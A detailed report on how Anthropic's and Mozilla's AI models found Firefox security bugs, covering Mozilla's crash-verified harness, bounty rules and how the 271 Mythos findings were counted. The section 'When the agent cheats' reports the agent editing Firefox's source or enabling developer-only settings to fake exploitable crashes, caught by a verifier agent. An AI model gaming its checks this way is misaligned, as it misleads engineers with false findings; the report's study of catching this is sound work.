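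Only a fifth of Anthropic's reports described vulnerabilities, and practically all the rest described ordinary bugs. The confirmation rate for curl's bounty was similar in 2023, at just under 18%, but about two thirds of the bounty's submissions up to the end of that year were neither vulnerabilities nor ordinary bugs.

Some of the 90 other bugs were assertion failures. An assertion is a check that stops the program if something the programmer assumed turns out to be false. Attackers often can't exploit a failed assertion. Mozilla said that these failures overlapped with what fuzzers usually find. Claude also found kinds of logic errors that Mozilla's fuzzers had missed. Grinstead told Axios that some of the bugs affected users without putting them at risk.

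In its May post, Mozilla credited Anthropic's team with three more CVEs for bugs sent in "a couple months ago". If these came from the same 112 reports, the total would be 25 vulnerabilities, or 22% of the reports.

The February advisory describes 13 of Claude's 22 findings as use-after-free errors, which AddressSanitizer is good at catching. It also lists five sandbox escapes, all credited to other researchers. So Claude's results were strongest where a machine could most easily confirm them, though two of the 22 bypassed protective features, and such flaws need not cause a crash.

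The 14 high-severity flaws equaled almost a fifth of the 73 high or critical ones that Mozilla patched in all of 2025. Anthropic also wrote that the 22 vulnerabilities were more than Firefox had received from all sources in any month of that year. But Mozilla's later chart shows 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025, probably because it includes bugs that Mozilla's own staff found and grouped under shared CVEs.

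Some readers doubted that the 22 flaws should count as vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also asked Claude to write working attacks for the flaws it had found. Claude succeeded in only two cases after several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both attacks worked only in a test environment without the sandbox and some of Firefox's other defences. One commenter on Hacker News found it interesting that Anthropic had counted flaws that the sandbox would have contained.

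An Anthropic employee who had worked at Mozilla replied that Mozilla had never required a complete attack before calling a Firefox bug a vulnerability. The employee was not neutral, but Mozilla's published severity ratings support the point, because they count a flaw inside the sandbox and a way out of it as separate vulnerabilities. The exploit test is better evidence of what Opus 4.6 could do for an attacker in early 2026 than of whether Mozilla needed to fix the bugs.

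### What made the reports trustworthy

Mozilla's team singled out minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept, and candidate patches as things that had helped it trust the submissions. Ben Asher and colleagues urged others who report AI findings to include similar evidence.

A minimal test case is the smallest input that still triggers the flaw. It shows that the flaw exists and makes the cause easier to find, because engineers have less irrelevant material to sort through. After the repair, testers can run it again to see whether the crash is gone.

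A public report from a researcher unconnected with Anthropic shows these steps. In February 2026, Watson told Mozilla about a memory error in Firefox's handling of style sheets in *Use-After-Free in StyleSheet::mAdopters with document or shadow root*, and noted that AI had helped with the writing. Watson attached the diagnosis from AddressSanitizer and a small web page that triggered the error. The report also included a second page, meant to make Firefox write to an address of the attacker's choice, and a debugger log of the crash that page caused.

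Watson's report resembles the false HTTP/3 report that curl received in May 2025, but his files worked. A Mozilla engineer ran the small page and confirmed the use-after-free. Another engineer cut the trigger down to a few lines of JavaScript and traced the underlying mistake to a different component. Someone at Mozilla then ran the second page, and Firefox crashed at the address `0x4141414141414179`, almost the same string of 41s that the curl reporter had made up. A tester later reproduced the crash with the small page on an affected build and verified that it was fixed in the patched builds.

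A proof of concept, in the usual sense, demonstrates what an attacker could do with a flaw, as Watson's second page does. Once maintainers know that a bug exists, a proof of concept helps them decide whether it is a vulnerability and how severe it is. For memory errors, Mozilla needs this help less than many projects do, because it treats a use-after-free as dangerous even without a demonstrated attack. A proof of concept matters more for flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a way to bypass a protective feature, because maintainers would otherwise have to work out the consequences from a written argument.

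A candidate patch is a proposed repair. It points to the lines the reporter thinks are wrong, which can save an engineer from searching for the cause, and a good patch also saves some of the work of writing the fix. It still needs careful review. Ben Asher and colleagues recommended testing both that the original bug is gone and that the rest of the program still works, and advised maintainers to examine an AI-written patch as closely as one from any other outside contributor.

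Even those tests can miss an underlying mistake. In Watson's case, Mozilla's engineer noticed that a small change to the style-sheet code would stop the test case from crashing but only "paper over" the problem, leaving the real mistake elsewhere. Mozilla made that change and also fixed the underlying mistake, because the engineer understood the code and because leaving the mistake would have meant checking every other feature that relied on the faulty code.

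Of the three items, the test case did most to distinguish Anthropic's reports from slop. A language model can easily produce a detailed attack description or a plausible patch for a flaw that does not exist. The false WebSocket report to curl in December 2023 included a proposed fix. A model can also invent a test case, but it fails when someone runs it. The failure is easier to interpret if the test is a single page that opens in a standard Mozilla build rather than an elaborate setup like the one in the HTTP/3 report.

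Another Hacker News commenter pointed out that a test case can prove that a flaw exists, but nothing comparable can prove that code is safe. The commenter had seen Claude describe a security boundary that did not hold. Anthropic's 112 reports therefore provide good evidence about false positives, but almost no evidence about how many flaws Claude missed in the files it scanned.

### The bounty rules of 13 March

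Mozilla began using AI analysis in its own security work and soon found dozens more vulnerabilities. It also changed the rules of its bug bounty on 13 March 2026, a week after the two companies announced their results. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) connected the changes to the growing volume of AI-assisted security reports.

Mozilla made a simple, reproducible test case a condition of payment. Previously, it paid more for good reports but could still reward one that only alerted it to a new vulnerability. For Firefox, Mozilla now also asks for either a crash record, such as an AddressSanitizer trace, or an explanation of the bug's cause, but it doesn't require a working attack. It asks reporters to keep long output out of the description, file each bug separately, and leave the severity rating to Mozilla.

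These requirements work against slop because someone who has only asked a chatbot for a vulnerability will usually have no working test case, and so can't expect to be paid. The priority rule is a little more lenient. Mozilla moves a report down the queue only if it has no credible evidence, so a researcher who finds a real flaw but can't trigger it reliably may lose the reward without being ignored. But a true report with weak evidence could still wait much longer.

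A test case doesn't prevent duplicates. Two people who find the same bug can each send an accurate report with a file that crashes Firefox, and Mozilla learns little from the second. Mozilla said that duplicates had recently increased and that some researchers had managed to "race" its internal tools. One would expect both when outsiders and Mozilla can run similar AI models on the same public code.

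Mozilla dealt with this under the heading "Novelty" by reserving seven days for its own automated tools to find a bug. A copy of the rules from April 2024 already included a seven-day period, but it was much narrower, since it began when the faulty code entered Firefox. If Mozilla found the bug within that week, an outsider could not claim a reward for it. The first outsider to report a fifteen-year-old bug could therefore be paid, because the week had long since passed.

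Mozilla's current rules extend the reserved week to newly available detection methods that Mozilla is already using. An outsider who runs a newly released model on old code may now lose the reward if Mozilla's own system finds the same bug within the week. Mozilla makes an exception if its own work on the bug has stalled and the outside report makes a fix possible, for example by supplying a reliable test case.

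Several outsiders can also report the same bug. If their reports arrive within 48 hours of each other, they share the reward, and a better report earns extra. The window was 72 hours in the 2024 copy.

The novelty rule saves Mozilla money and discourages people from repeating searches Mozilla already runs, but someone still has to recognise each duplicate. Neither rule limits the number of reports that are both accurate and new.

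## February to April 2026: how Mozilla's system rejects false findings

By the spring of 2026, Mozilla had a new internal system in which AI models searched Firefox for security bugs and tested what they found. Over the previous few years, its engineers had asked models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for vulnerabilities in high-risk parts of the code. Mozilla wrote in its May 2026 post that these experiments had shown some promise but produced too many false positives to be practical on a larger scale.

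The models in those early audits read code without running it. To find a use-after-free this way, a model has to establish that the browser can run the code that frees a block of memory and then the code that uses it, and that nothing in between prevents the mistake. A check that prevents it may be in a different file. A model that has not seen that file can still write a convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist, and someone at Mozilla then has to find the check. Slop reports created the same kind of work for curl's maintainers, but Mozilla had asked for its reports.

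Firefox has tens of thousands of source files. If a model raised one false alarm in each of 10,000 of them, and each alarm took the three person-hours assumed earlier to dismiss, one engineer would need about 17 years to get through them all.

### A search that has to end in a crash

After fixing the first bugs that Anthropic sent in February 2026, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its existing fuzzing systems. A harness is the software around an AI model that gives it tools, runs its tests and checks its results. *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026) describes how Mozilla's harness works, based on an interview with Brian Grinstead.

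The harness searches one file at a time, so Mozilla first has to decide which files to search. A language model scores each file on how likely it is to contain a memory error and how easily a web page could reach its code. A large file that web pages use constantly, such as `document.cpp`, scores high on both. Mozilla then adjusts the search order using records of earlier runs, for example if it has already searched a file heavily or keeps finding the same bugs there. The scores can be rough, because a bad one only wastes some computing time.

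The main agent, a model that can use tools and act on the results, then gets the file and a prompt. The prompt says, in effect, that the file contains a security bug and that the agent's job is to find the evidence, although Mozilla doesn't know whether the bug exists. If someone gave a chatbot the same instruction and forwarded its answer, the result would probably be a false report, since a model that has to name a bug will usually name one. The instruction does much less harm in Mozilla's harness, which rejects any answer without a working test case.

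The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong. It works out how a web page could make Firefox run the suspicious lines, and writes a page intended to trigger the error. A tool opens the page in a build of Firefox with AddressSanitizer and returns the result. If nothing happens, the agent revises the page or the hypothesis and tries again.

One of the bugs Mozilla found this way had been in Firefox for 15 years. It involved `<legend>`, the HTML element that labels a group of form fields, and triggering it required unusual conditions in several distant parts of the browser. The agent's first thirteen attempts failed, and the fourteenth crashed Firefox. The engineers received the page that caused the crash, so they didn't have to read through the thirteen failed attempts.

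Mozilla has released some of the harness's tools, and the *fx-audit-mcp* page on PyPI explains what they count as a crash. When an agent tests the JavaScript engine outside the full browser, a run counts as a crash if the operating system killed the program or if AddressSanitizer or a similar checker printed a diagnosis. An ordinary JavaScript error does not count. For the full browser, the tool also filters out crashes that match a list of known signatures, so that common hangs at shutdown aren't mistaken for new bugs.

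According to Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*, anyone can build a simple version of the harness by running Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a single prompt. Mozilla built most of its additions to run many searches at once and to catch the ways an agent could produce a crash without finding a bug.

### When the agent cheats

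An agent that must produce a crash can do so by changing the test conditions. Grinstead described cases in which the agent quietly edited Firefox's source code to create a vulnerability and then exploited it, and others in which it turned on settings that only developers use. AddressSanitizer correctly reported a crash each time, but no attacker could have caused it in an ordinary copy of Firefox.

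Telling the agent that a bug exists probably makes this more likely. If the file has no bug that a web page can reach, the agent cannot succeed honestly, and according to the prompt, failure means it has not looked hard enough.

Mozilla therefore added a second agent, the verifier, which examines each successful test for edited source code, unrealistic settings and other invalid assumptions. It can't reject every test that involves edited code, because Mozilla allows some edits when the first agent is looking for a sandbox escape. To simulate an attacker who has already taken over a restricted content process, the first agent changes the code that runs there, then tries to gain control of the parent process. An edit to the parent process would make the test meaningless. The verifier has to tell the two kinds of edit apart, which takes more judgement than checking for a crash.

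The verifier is a language model checking another language model's work, and it can make mistakes too. But its task is much narrower than that of the models in the early audits. The crash has already happened, and the verifier only has to decide whether the test was fair.

### From a crash to a release

Mozilla started small, using Claude Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes while engineers watched in a terminal and adjusted the prompts. Once this worked well, they ran many searches in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each with one target file. Grinstead explained in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that each machine has its own copy of Firefox's source code and cannot publish changes to it. After the machine stores its findings in an internal database, Mozilla destroys the machine, along with any code that an agent edited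 to simulate an attack, except what goes into the bug report.

Two machines working on different files can find the same bug, and a fuzzer or an outside researcher may already have reported it. The pipeline, Mozilla's name for the whole process around the harness, compares new findings with known issues before engineers spend time on them. The released tools include functions for searching Bugzilla and reading comments on existing bugs. The remaining findings go through triage like any other security report.

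For confirmed bugs, another agent writes a possible fix. The harness applies it, rebuilds Firefox and opens the original page again. In one case Grinstead described, the agent's fix was correct but limited. An experienced engineer recognised that the same check was missing in several related places and broadened the fix.

Mozilla's engineers write the fixes themselves, usually using the AI's patch as a model. Grinstead said in TechCrunch's *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity* that for every bug in the May post, one engineer had written the patch and another had reviewed it, and said of this work that Mozilla had "not found it to be automatable".

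The system automated the search and much of the checking, but people still fixed the bugs. It uses more computing time, but each report takes less time to triage and more of the reports describe real bugs. Mozilla has not published the cost of that computing.

### Flaws that don't crash

Grinstead told Help Net Security that the pipeline filters out false positives very reliably if it has a "clearly defined success condition". For memory errors, he said, "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't".

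In the model's reports, the condition replaces a claim about everything the browser might do, such as "An attacker could corrupt memory here," with a claim about one run of one program, such as "This page makes this build of Firefox use memory it has already freed." Anyone with the page and the build can check the second claim.

A failed test is much weaker evidence, since the bug may exist even though the agent has not found the right trigger. The harness drops such findings anyway, which may discard real bugs but keeps doubtful ones from reaching engineers. This is a sensible choice for a project with more findings than it can quickly fix.

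Many security flaws have no such condition. A browser may show the wrong address for a page, or send private data to the wrong site, without touching any memory it shouldn't, and AddressSanitizer would report nothing. To test for this kind of logic error, somebody would have to define what the browser should have done in a form a program can check.

One of the twelve bug reports that Mozilla made public in May shows another difficulty, because the flaw it describes does not cause a crash. A compromised content process could send any image to the parent process as wallpaper, and the parent process would decode it. This is dangerous because image decoders sometimes have vulnerabilities, and an attacker who knew of one could use it to escape the sandbox. Recognizing the flaw requires judging that the parent process should not trust an image from that source, which Mozilla described as reasoning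 that is difficult to automate.

The system found some such flaws, but a Firefox security engineer, posting as mccr8 on Hacker News, said its findings leaned towards memory corruption because those bugs passed the validator most easily. He suggested adding a JavaScript function to Firefox that crashes only when called in the parent process. An agent could then prove that it had run its own code there by triggering the crash. He was unsure whether this would turn up subtler bugs.

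Mozdeco, the Mozilla employee quoted earlier, said that easily more than 90% of the bugs under discussion had a working test case. The rest came from manual auditing, and people still had to judge the argument for those.

### Fewer than fifteen false positives

Grinstead told Help Net Security that fewer than 15 false findings in total had reached Mozilla's engineers, and that most occurred because the agent had changed a precondition, for example by enabling a testing preference or using a private interface that web pages cannot call. Whenever the engineers saw one, they updated the harness to prevent similar mistakes.

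Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found in Firefox 150, the April release. Grinstead said there were "fewer than 15" false findings. On these numbers, at most about 5% of the findings were false (15 out of 286).

The denominator is uncertain, however. Grinstead seems to have counted false positives for the whole pipeline, while the 271 are the bugs from one model in one release. Mozilla's breakdown of April's fixes listed another 111 bugs that its own staff had found. Mozilla attributed roughly a third of these to Mythos in other releases and another third to the pipeline with other models. Adding those 74 or so bugs lowers the bound to about 4%. Bugs that the pipeline found before April, or that Mozilla had not yet fixed, would lower it further.

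The count of false findings could also be too low, because Grinstead could count only those that somebody recognised. If an engineer fixed a crash without noticing that no real web page could cause it, the crash would count as a true finding. Duplicates don't count as false either, though they take time to handle. "False" here means only that the bug doesn't occur under realistic conditions, so a bug that does occur counts as true even if an attacker couldn't exploit it.

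Even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be only half the share of reports that curl marked as slop in 2025.

Few of the findings that reached engineers were false, but the models may have produced a great many bad ideas, most of which never got that far. On the forum Lobsters, readers of Mozilla's post asked how many suspected bugs the models had raised before Mozilla arrived at the confirmed ones, a number Mozilla has not published. One Firefox developer vaguely remembered an early count in the mid-thousands for the Claude models. If it was 5,000, only about one in twenty became one of the 271 confirmed bugs, although some of the others may have been duplicates, ordinary bugs or real flaws without a working test.

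Some of the failed attempts showed that an earlier defense was working. Outside researchers had previously escaped the sandbox through prototype pollution, in which an attacker changes a JavaScript object that other objects inherit from and so changes how they all behave. Mozilla responded by freezing those objects in the parent process. In the harness's logs, its engineers found many attempts at the same kind of attack, all of which failed because of that change.

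The 5% also doesn't measure how many bugs the system missed. Mozilla was still using AI models to find and fix security bugs in November 2026, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). That month, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, but if many are older, months of searching with Mythos and other models had missed many bugs.

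### Better models or a better harness?

Mozilla attributed the sudden improvement to much more capable models and to its engineers becoming much better at steering them, running them at scale and filtering their output. Grinstead split the credit close to 50-50, according to Lenny's Newsletter. He did not base the split on a measurement, and it isn't clear that one could, because each factor affects how much the other helps.

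A made-up example shows why. Suppose a weaker model and a stronger model each suggest 1,000 possible bugs. Of the weaker model's suggestions, 5% are real bugs, and it can write a working test case for half of those. Of the stronger model's, 20% are real, and it can write a test case for 80% of those. For both models, 0.2% of the wrong suggestions get through the checks, for instance because the agent cheated and the verifier didn't notice.

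| | Real bugs reported | False reports | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no checks | 50 | 950 | 95% |
| Weaker model, with checks | 25 | 1.9 | 7% |
| Stronger model, no checks | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| Stronger model, with checks | 160 | 1.6 | 1% |

In this example, the checks account for most of the gain in accuracy. Without them, the stronger model would still send four false reports for every real one, so Mozilla could not have used it at scale. Among the checked reports, switching to the stronger model raises the number of real bugs from 25 to 160. A stronger model might also be better at cheating, which is not included in the example.

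The evidence from Firefox roughly fits this account. The harness was already useful before Mythos. With Opus 4.6, Mozilla found what it called an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some that required complex reasoning about how Firefox's processes interact, but it gave no count. The chart Mozilla published with the post shows 25 security fixes in January 2026, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. The February figure includes many of Anthropic's findings, so the chart doesn't show how much Mozilla's harness contributed.

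In April, about 37 of the fixes came from the pipeline running models other than Mythos. Mozilla averaged 21 to 22 security fixes a month from all sources in 2025, so the pipeline would have been a major source of fixes even without Mythos, its best model.

But roughly 37 more came from other methods, such as fuzzing, which is also above the 2025 average for all methods combined. Mozilla may have been searching harder in general, or clearing older bugs at the same time. Part of the increase might therefore have little to do with the models or the harness.

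Mythos accounted for about 308 of the April fixes, about eight times as many as the other models in the same pipeline. This is the best sign that the model mattered a great deal, though Mozilla has not said how much computing time each model received or which files it searched. Mozilla also wrote that replacing the model was trivial once the pipeline existed, and that better models found more potential bugs, wrote better test cases and explained the problems more clearly.

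Another Mozilla engineer, posting as IainIreland in the discussion on frontpage, argued that Opus and Mythos need not differ hugely in kind. He thought Mythos had become just capable enough for simple prompts in a loop to work very well. He said Mozilla had not used particularly clever prompts, especially at the beginning. He thought very good prompts might get similar results from Opus 4.6, but he knew of nobody who had managed it.

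Grinstead told TechCrunch that reports from outside researchers had improved as well. Those researchers didn't have Mozilla's pipeline, but they may well have built harnesses of their own, so this is only weak evidence that the model contributed to the improvement.

### Why 22 against 271 is not a controlled comparison

Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quoted Mozilla's April announcement that Opus 4.6 had found 22 bugs for Firefox 148 and Mythos had then found 271 for Firefox 150. These counts alone do not show that Mythos was twelve times better at finding vulnerabilities.

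The model was only one of several things that changed. Anthropic searched with Opus and its own tools, while Mozilla used Mythos on a later version of Firefox, with a harness connected to its own fuzzing systems and engineers who knew the code. Neither company has published how much computing time it used or how far the two sets of files overlapped. Readers on Lobsters noticed that Mozilla also had not said whether the harness changed between its own work with Opus and its work with Mythos.

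Mythos searched Firefox after Opus, and nobody knows whether that order helped or hurt its results overall. It may have hurt because Mozilla had already fixed most of the bugs that Opus reported, probably including the easiest ones to find. But Mozilla also had more experience by the time it used Mythos, and could use earlier results to choose its targets.

One commenter on the Linux news site LWN objected that the models should have searched the same code under the same conditions, with a test for statistical significance. malmedal (2026) replied in *another positive from the blog* that Firefox's developers were trying to improve their software, not write an academic paper, and that the result was still useful for people deciding whether to try Mythos. Both points are fair, since a manager can reasonably infer that searching again with a newer model and a good harness is worthwhile, but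 not how much of the improvement came from the model.

In a proper comparison, both models would examine the same files in the same version of Firefox with the same computing budget, both with and without the ability to test suspected bugs. Mozilla could have run one, but it had hundreds of confirmed bugs waiting for fixes and little reason to use engineers' time on a comparison.

Cloudflare (2026), which also had early access to Mythos, argued that the system around the models matters more than which model is currently best. This describes how Mozilla controlled its false positives well, but it fits the number of bugs found less well, since other models in Mozilla's pipeline found far fewer.

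IainIreland described a small case that showed both factors. After fixing one of the bugs Mythos had found, he asked Opus to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. Opus flagged a possible one. When he asked for a test case, Opus worked on it for 20 minutes and then reported that it couldn't produce one. The test-case requirement had stopped a false finding, as intended. He suspected that Mythos would have worked out a little sooner why the idea was wrong and had more time left to look for a real bug.

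## April and May 2026: the 271 Firefox bugs and how they were counted

On 21 April 2026, Mozilla released Firefox 150 and announced that the release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, described the "vertigo" his team felt when the findings came in. He wrote that a single such bug in a well-defended program would have been a red alert in 2025. If he meant high-severity bugs in general, he was exaggerating, because Mozilla patched 73 high- or critical-severity bugs that year.

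Holley went further, writing that Mozilla had found "no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find that this model can't", and that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

The second claim depends on the first. A browser maker has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Mozilla's automated tools, mainly fuzzers, worked better on some parts of the code than on others, and only a few experts could find the remaining bugs by reading the code. An attacker could therefore spend months of expert work on one flaw and be fairly confident that Mozilla's tools would not find it first. If a machine can find whatever an expert can, at low cost, the attacker loses much of this advantage.

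Holley added that an elite human researcher could have found everything Mythos found. He didn't expect future models to reveal flaws beyond human understanding, since people design Firefox in modules they can reason about. "The defects are finite," he wrote, and defenders could finally find them all. The number is finite at any given moment, but developers keep adding code, and some of it contains new mistakes. Holley acknowledged in a footnote that as AI writes more code, programs may outgrow human understanding, and bugs may become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

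On his blog, Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Holley, provided that defenders can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Others wanted more evidence. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) pointed out that Holley had given no details about the bugs' severity. In the comments on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a reader called karath took the announcement as a sign that Mythos was more than marketing, but suspected Mozilla of being "deliberately evasive" about every statistic except the number of fixes.

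Outsiders could not repeat the search, because Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* says that selected companies had access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme and that Mozilla had a separate arrangement. The bug reports were also still private.

The security advisory for Firefox 150 gives some reason to doubt the claim that the model could find every category of flaw. Mozilla (2026) credits individual researchers with finding seven ways around protective features and a spoofing flaw, which lets one thing pose as another, but describes the bugs found by its own staff almost entirely as memory errors. Mythos might have been able to find the other kinds too, and some of those researchers may have used AI themselves. But Holley's claim is based on Mozilla not having seen a counterexample. A stronger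 test would be to give the model old code containing flaws that people had found by other means and count how many it missed, but Mozilla reported no such test.

### Twelve reports, opened early

Mozilla answered some of the doubts on 7 May by publishing twelve of the bug reports. It normally keeps such reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Mozilla called the early release a "calculated decision" and justified it by citing the great interest in the subject and the need for other projects to act quickly.

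The engineers tried to choose reports from different parts of the browser but conceded that the selection was "somewhat arbitrary". Mozilla also had a reason to choose impressive examples, because it wanted to persuade other projects to use AI in the same way. The twelve reports are therefore better evidence of what the system could do at its best than of what it usually did.

At least one of the twelve does not seem to be among the 271, because Mozilla had already fixed it in Firefox 149. *Heap-use-after-free in PWebTransport*, tsmith's report on this bug, shows how detailed these reports could be. It describes a flaw in WebTransport, a way for web pages to exchange data with servers. A page can supply a list of fingerprints for the certificates it will accept from a server. Firefox's parent process could read this list in one thread (a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others)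 while another thread was deleting it. The attack makes the list 10,000 entries long so that reading it takes longer and the deletion is more likely to happen partway through. According to the report, this worked within one or two attempts.

The report identifies the faulty lines and points out that a lock protected the neighbouring data but not this list. It also lists the steps of an attack, suggests a fix, and comes with a crash record, a test page and the code changes needed to simulate a compromised content process. The engineer who fixed the bug described the patch as straightforward.

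The report described a real flaw but rated it critical, which seems too high by Mozilla's definition because it contained no indication that the flaw was public or that attackers were using it. False reports to curl often had inflated ratings too.

### What the fuzzers had missed

The oldest flaw in the sample had been in Firefox for 20 years. It was in the code for XSLT, a language for converting structured documents into other formats, such as web pages. XSLT has a function called `key()` for looking up parts of a document, and Firefox keeps information for these lookups in a table in memory. When Firefox reorganises the table, it moves the contents to a new block of memory and frees the old one. If one `key()` call started while another was still running, the second call could make Firefox move the table while the first still held an address in the old block. The first call would then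 use memory that had already been freed, an error known as a use-after-free.

A fuzzer will rarely produce a document that does this, because its random changes would have to both nest the calls and make the table move at exactly the wrong moment. Someone who reads the code can notice that the saved address may become invalid, then work out which document would cause this.

Human experts had also examined this part of Firefox. In early 2025, Ivan Fratric of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported a different XSLT flaw, and Mozilla (2025) later made his report public. The function that compared items for sorting could return inconsistent results, which could make Firefox access memory out of bounds. The 20-year-old bug was one of several high-severity XSLT bugs that Mozilla fixed during its AI search, so experts had left quite a lot to find.

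Another of the twelve reports describes a counter that overflows. A cell in an HTML table can extend over several rows, and the page sets the number of rows with an attribute called `rowspan`. The HTML standard limits the value to 65,534. A value of zero means that the cell covers all the remaining rows in its group.

Firefox stores the number of rows in a 16-bit field, which can hold values up to 65,535. If a page specifies a larger number, Firefox reduces it to the limit. A `rowspan` of zero is under the limit, so Firefox leaves it unchanged. But the page could then add more than 65,535 rows, and the actual number of rows would no longer fit in the field. A counter that overflows like this typically starts again from zero, so later calculations use a number that is far too small.

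More than a decade ago, a Firefox developer explained in Mozilla's bug tracker that this field had only 13 bits, which limited cells to 8,190 rows. The developer suggested taking three more bits from the column-span field, which would have given this field its present width of 16 bits.

Mozilla described the test case as extremely small and said that fuzzers had missed the bug for years. A short script can add the rows. A fuzzer can easily set `rowspan` to zero and add rows, but nothing in particular would lead it to add 65,536 of them to the same table. Fuzzers also depend on running many tests quickly, and such a large table would slow them down. A model that has read both the rule about zero and the size of the field can calculate how many rows to add.

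The wallpaper report mentioned earlier, in which a content process could make the parent process decode any image, shows a different limitation of fuzzing. Decoding an image is normal behaviour, so a fuzzer could send thousands of images this way without detecting a problem unless one of them triggered a bug in the decoder. The mistake was trusting the source of the image, and a fuzzer can't detect that kind of mistake.

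This was also a less immediate danger than the other two, because it depended on an image decoder flaw that Mozilla called "hypothetical". But Mozilla could block this attack without waiting for someone to find such a flaw.

In some of the other reports, the agent had to create unusual conditions for its test. One involved a malicious DNS server, which gives false or malformed answers when a browser asks for a website's numerical address. The agent simulated it by intercepting the function calls that Firefox uses to contact DNS servers. Another bug occurred after a person chose a colour in Firefox's colour picker. An automated test can't normally do this, so the agent changed the picker to simulate the choice.

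Four of the twelve reports describe possible routes from a compromised content process to the parent process. Mozilla called such bugs "notoriously difficult" to find with fuzzing. It had made some progress with new fuzzing methods but said AI covered this part of the browser much more thoroughly. Another report describes a serious error in code that Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had already fuzzed extensively. A wrong comparison there could make Firefox skip setting up an object in WebAssembly, a format for running fast compiled programs in web pages.

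### The severity ratings and the April total

The May post also gave the severity ratings that were missing in April and broke down all 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in that month's releases.

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Bugs fixed in April | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 64% |
| – rated high | 180 | 43% |
| – rated moderate | 80 | 19% |
| – rated low | 11 | 3% |
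| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 | 10% |
| Other internal discoveries | 111 | 26% |
| – Mythos, fixed in other releases | about 37 | 9% |
| – the same pipeline with other models | about 37 | 9% |
| – fuzzing and other methods | about 37 | 9% |
| Total | 423 | 100% |

Two thirds of the 271 bugs were high-severity. The proportion was almost the same in February, when Mozilla gave that rating to 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities Anthropic had found with Opus 4.6. Mythos found many more bugs, but their average severity was about the same by Mozilla's ratings. These ratings are a rough measure because Mozilla bases many of them on the kind of memory error. Two collections consisting mostly of memory errors will therefore tend to get similar ratings, even if the bugs in one are much easier to exploit.

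Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. The highest monthly total before April was 76, in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. April's total was more than five times that record and about 20 times the monthly average for 2025.

These figures show when Mozilla shipped the fixes, not when it found the bugs. Firefox 150 contained results from a longer search, so the April figure makes the work look more exceptional than it was. Adding the 61 fixes in February and 76 in March gives 560 over three months, or about 187 a month, which is still almost nine times the 2025 average.

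The 41 bugs reported from outside are more than the total for a typical month in 2025, and Mozilla noted a significant rise in outside reports over the preceding few months. The April increase therefore didn't come entirely from Mozilla's own search, although some of the outsiders were probably using AI too.

### Hundreds of bugs, three CVEs

Readers who looked for the 271 bugs in the Firefox 150 advisory could not find them. Celos, a commenter on Schneier's blog, found only three entries that credited Claude, one rated high and two moderate. Celos said this looked "a bit different" from Mozilla's announcement.

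Celos had read the advisory correctly, but those three entries were bugs that Anthropic had sent separately, not part of the 271. Mozilla normally gives each bug reported by outsiders a separate CVE, but it groups bugs its own staff find into what it calls rollups. Firefox 150 had three rollups, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total.

The rollups contain 45 more bugs than the 271 credited to Mythos. Mozilla explained that its security team also uses fuzzing, manual inspection and other AI models. This fits the April breakdown, in which other models and methods account for about 74 of the bugs found internally across all the month's releases.

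The number of CVEs depends heavily on who runs the model. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs for the 22 vulnerabilities that Anthropic found with Opus and reported, but it put the 271 bugs it found by running Mythos itself into three rollups. If Anthropic had run Mythos and reported the same bugs one by one, the advisory could have had hundreds more entries. Mozilla also pointed out that some browser makers don't give CVEs to bugs they find themselves, so comparing CVE totals between browsers would be misleading.

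The advisory does not show how many of the bugs Mythos found. The three rollups credit named Mozilla employees and the company's fuzzing team, and do not mention an AI model. Outsiders can see that Mozilla reported 316 internally found bugs, but they have to rely on Mozilla's own records for the figure of 271.

### "Zero-day" and "high severity"

Schneier and Ars Technica both called the 271 bugs "zero-days" in their headlines. In the narrow sense, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers are using before the software's maker has a fix, so the maker has had zero days to prepare. The Firefox flaw that ESET reported in October 2024 was one. Some people use the term for any flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. A commenter on Schneier on Security said the headline was wrong because Mythos had found "vulnerabilities", most of which were not zero-days.

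Mozilla had encouraged the confusion by putting "zero-days" in the title of its announcement, though the text called the bugs vulnerabilities. Its May post did not discuss the word. None of the 271 bugs received Mozilla's critical rating, which implies that Mozilla knew of no attacks using them. They were therefore not zero-days in the narrow sense. Someone could still have been using one in secret, especially since some of the bugs the system found were 15 or 20 years old.

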